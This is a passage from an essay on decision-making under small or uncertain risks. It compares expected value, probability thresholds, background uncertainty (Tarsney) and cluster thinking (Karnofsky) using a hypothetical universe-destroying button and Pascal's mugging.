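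Ignoring small risks is dangerous when there are many of them. Suppose someone ignores risks below one in 100,000, and a button has a one in 200,000 chance of destroying the universe. Each press has an expected value of about −4, but they count only the gain of 1. If they press it 200,000 times, the chance that they destroy the universe is 63%.

Dividing up a large risk causes a similar problem. If the button has a 50% chance of destroying the universe, at one of a billion equally likely moments, the probability for each moment is only one in two billion. A person who ignored each of these possibilities separately would ignore the entire risk. To avoid this, they need to combine outcomes that are about equally bad before applying the threshold, and somebody has to decide which ones.

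Nobody has an obvious threshold to recommend. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a LessWrong post, says that people have written little about how to choose one on principle. It also considers simply maximising expected value, in which case there are "no Pascal's muggings, only bad bets", but cites recent work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen claiming that risk neutrality leads to contradictions.

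### Using uncertainty about everything else

Stochastic dominance is a much less controversial principle, but on its own it doesn't rule out pressing the button. Pressing has a 50% chance of reaching a value of 1, which is impossible if we decline, so neither option dominates. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) shows that dominance can settle many more choices if we also consider our uncertainty about the rest of the world.

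Tarsney gives the example of a young person choosing a retirement fund. She cares about her total wealth when she retires, which includes assets this choice doesn't affect. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value of the world doesn't know how much value it contains apart from the consequences of their own action. He calls this background uncertainty.

For any level of total value, pressing the button and surviving helps the world reach that level only if the background value is less than 1 unit short of it. Destroying the universe makes the world miss the level if the background value is above it by less than 1,000,000. Unless the background value is known very precisely, it is more likely to fall in the second range, whichever level we choose. If its distribution has exponential tails, a standard deviation of a little over 2 good deeds is enough for declining to dominate pressing.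 With a bell curve, declining wouldn't dominate, because the tails fall too quickly.

In the mugging, however, handing over the wallet dominates keeping it only if the same type of distribution has a standard deviation of at least about 14 quadrillion good deeds. Below that, Pascal may do either. This illustrates Tarsney's main result that background uncertainty can make it irrational to refuse an ordinary gamble with a higher expected value. Much more uncertainty is needed when the advantage depends on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

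For double or nothing, playing dominates declining once the standard deviation of a person's background uncertainty reaches about 35 times the value of everything at stake, so the person is required to play. With less background uncertainty, they may play or decline.

Tarsney assumes that the background value doesn't depend on the choice. This assumption fits badly with an action that could destroy the universe, because it would destroy most of the background too. We can count only value that the button can't affect, such as the good that people have already done. Our uncertainty about that value is certainly greater than 2 good deeds, so the argument against pressing still holds. It is much less clear that we are uncertain enough to be required to play double or nothing.

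### Comparing the rules

The table gives each rule's answer in the four cases. The limit and the threshold are both one in a million, and Buchak's rule uses squared probabilities.

| Rule | Button | Original mugging | 50% or 40% risk | Double or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Decline | Pay | 40% | Play |
| Maximin | Decline | Keep wallet | No preference | Decline |
| Precautionary principle | Decline | Doesn't apply | No guidance | Unclear |
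| Chichilnisky's rule, 10% weight on the worst outcome | Decline | Pay | 40% | Decline |
| Limit on the probability of catastrophe | Decline | Pay | 40% | Decline |
| Variance penalty, weight 1 | Decline | Keep wallet | 40% | Decline |
| Bounded utility, as above | Decline | Keep wallet | 40% | Decline |
| Buchak's rule | Decline | Keep wallet, unless the reward exceeds 10³² | 40% | Decline |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Decline | Keep wallet | 40% | Play |
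| Dominance with background uncertainty | Decline | Either, unless uncertainty is vast | 40% | Either, or play if uncertainty is large |

All of these rules imply that we should leave the button alone, so the button case is a weak test of a cautious rule. Passing all four tests isn't enough to make a rule acceptable either, since the variance penalty passes them and still ranks certain destruction above an even chance of survival.

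### Demanding better evidence

These rules mostly take the probabilities as given. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), another essay by Karnofsky, is about decisions in which the calculation itself may be wrong. Someone using sequence thinking puts their best guesses into a single model and accepts its conclusion, while someone using cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain one can count. Under cluster thinking, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

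The essay compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the second charity by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95% again, to allow for various doubts. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, which was so large that the second charity still ranks higher. A cluster thinker chooses vaccination because the more reliable considerations favour it.

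Cluster thinking often comes with what Karnofsky calls "regression to normality", or demanding stronger support for stranger actions. He imagines a drunk person who has thought of an argument for jumping from a height. They shouldn't trust themselves to correct the argument while drunk, and would do better to avoid unusual actions until they are sober.

Cluster thinking helps if someone has a clever but doubtful argument for pressing the button. Pressing would be strange and drastic, so the argument would need very strong support. In the standing example, the odds are not in doubt. Karnofsky says sequence thinking and cluster thinking agree when an expected value calculation is reliable enough, so a cluster thinker should decline to press too.

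Cluster thinking becomes dangerous when pressing the button is already normal. Suppose workers press a button every morning to start a machine. Then an engineer warns that the previous night's repairs may have made the button capable of destroying the universe. Her argument is uncertain and its conclusion is bizarre, so a cluster thinker may give it little weight and let the workers start the machine as usual.

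Karnofsky's simplified formula for combining models can go badly wrong here. Like his earlier formula, it weights each estimate in proportion to one over its variance, so more uncertain estimates count for less. Suppose the usual view is that pressing is worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1, while the engineer's model gives −500,000, with a standard deviation of 500,000. The combined estimate is 0.999998, so the formula recommends pressing. The uncertainty in this case is about the estimate itself, but the formula still gives almost no weight to a possible catastrophe.

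GiveWell acknowledges that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to very bad beliefs. Karnofsky thinks most people already do it far too much. He also admits he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks, because they first looked like naive chains of logic.

Another principle in the essay handles the machine better. The more harmful an action is in itself, the stronger the case for its benefits should be. If we extend this to actions that may be harmful, the workers need good evidence that the button is safe before they press it, even if they have pressed a similar one every day for years. They can wait for that evidence if stopping the machine only means losing a morning's work. If the machine keeps a nuclear reactor cool, stopping it is dangerous too, and they have to compare the two risks.
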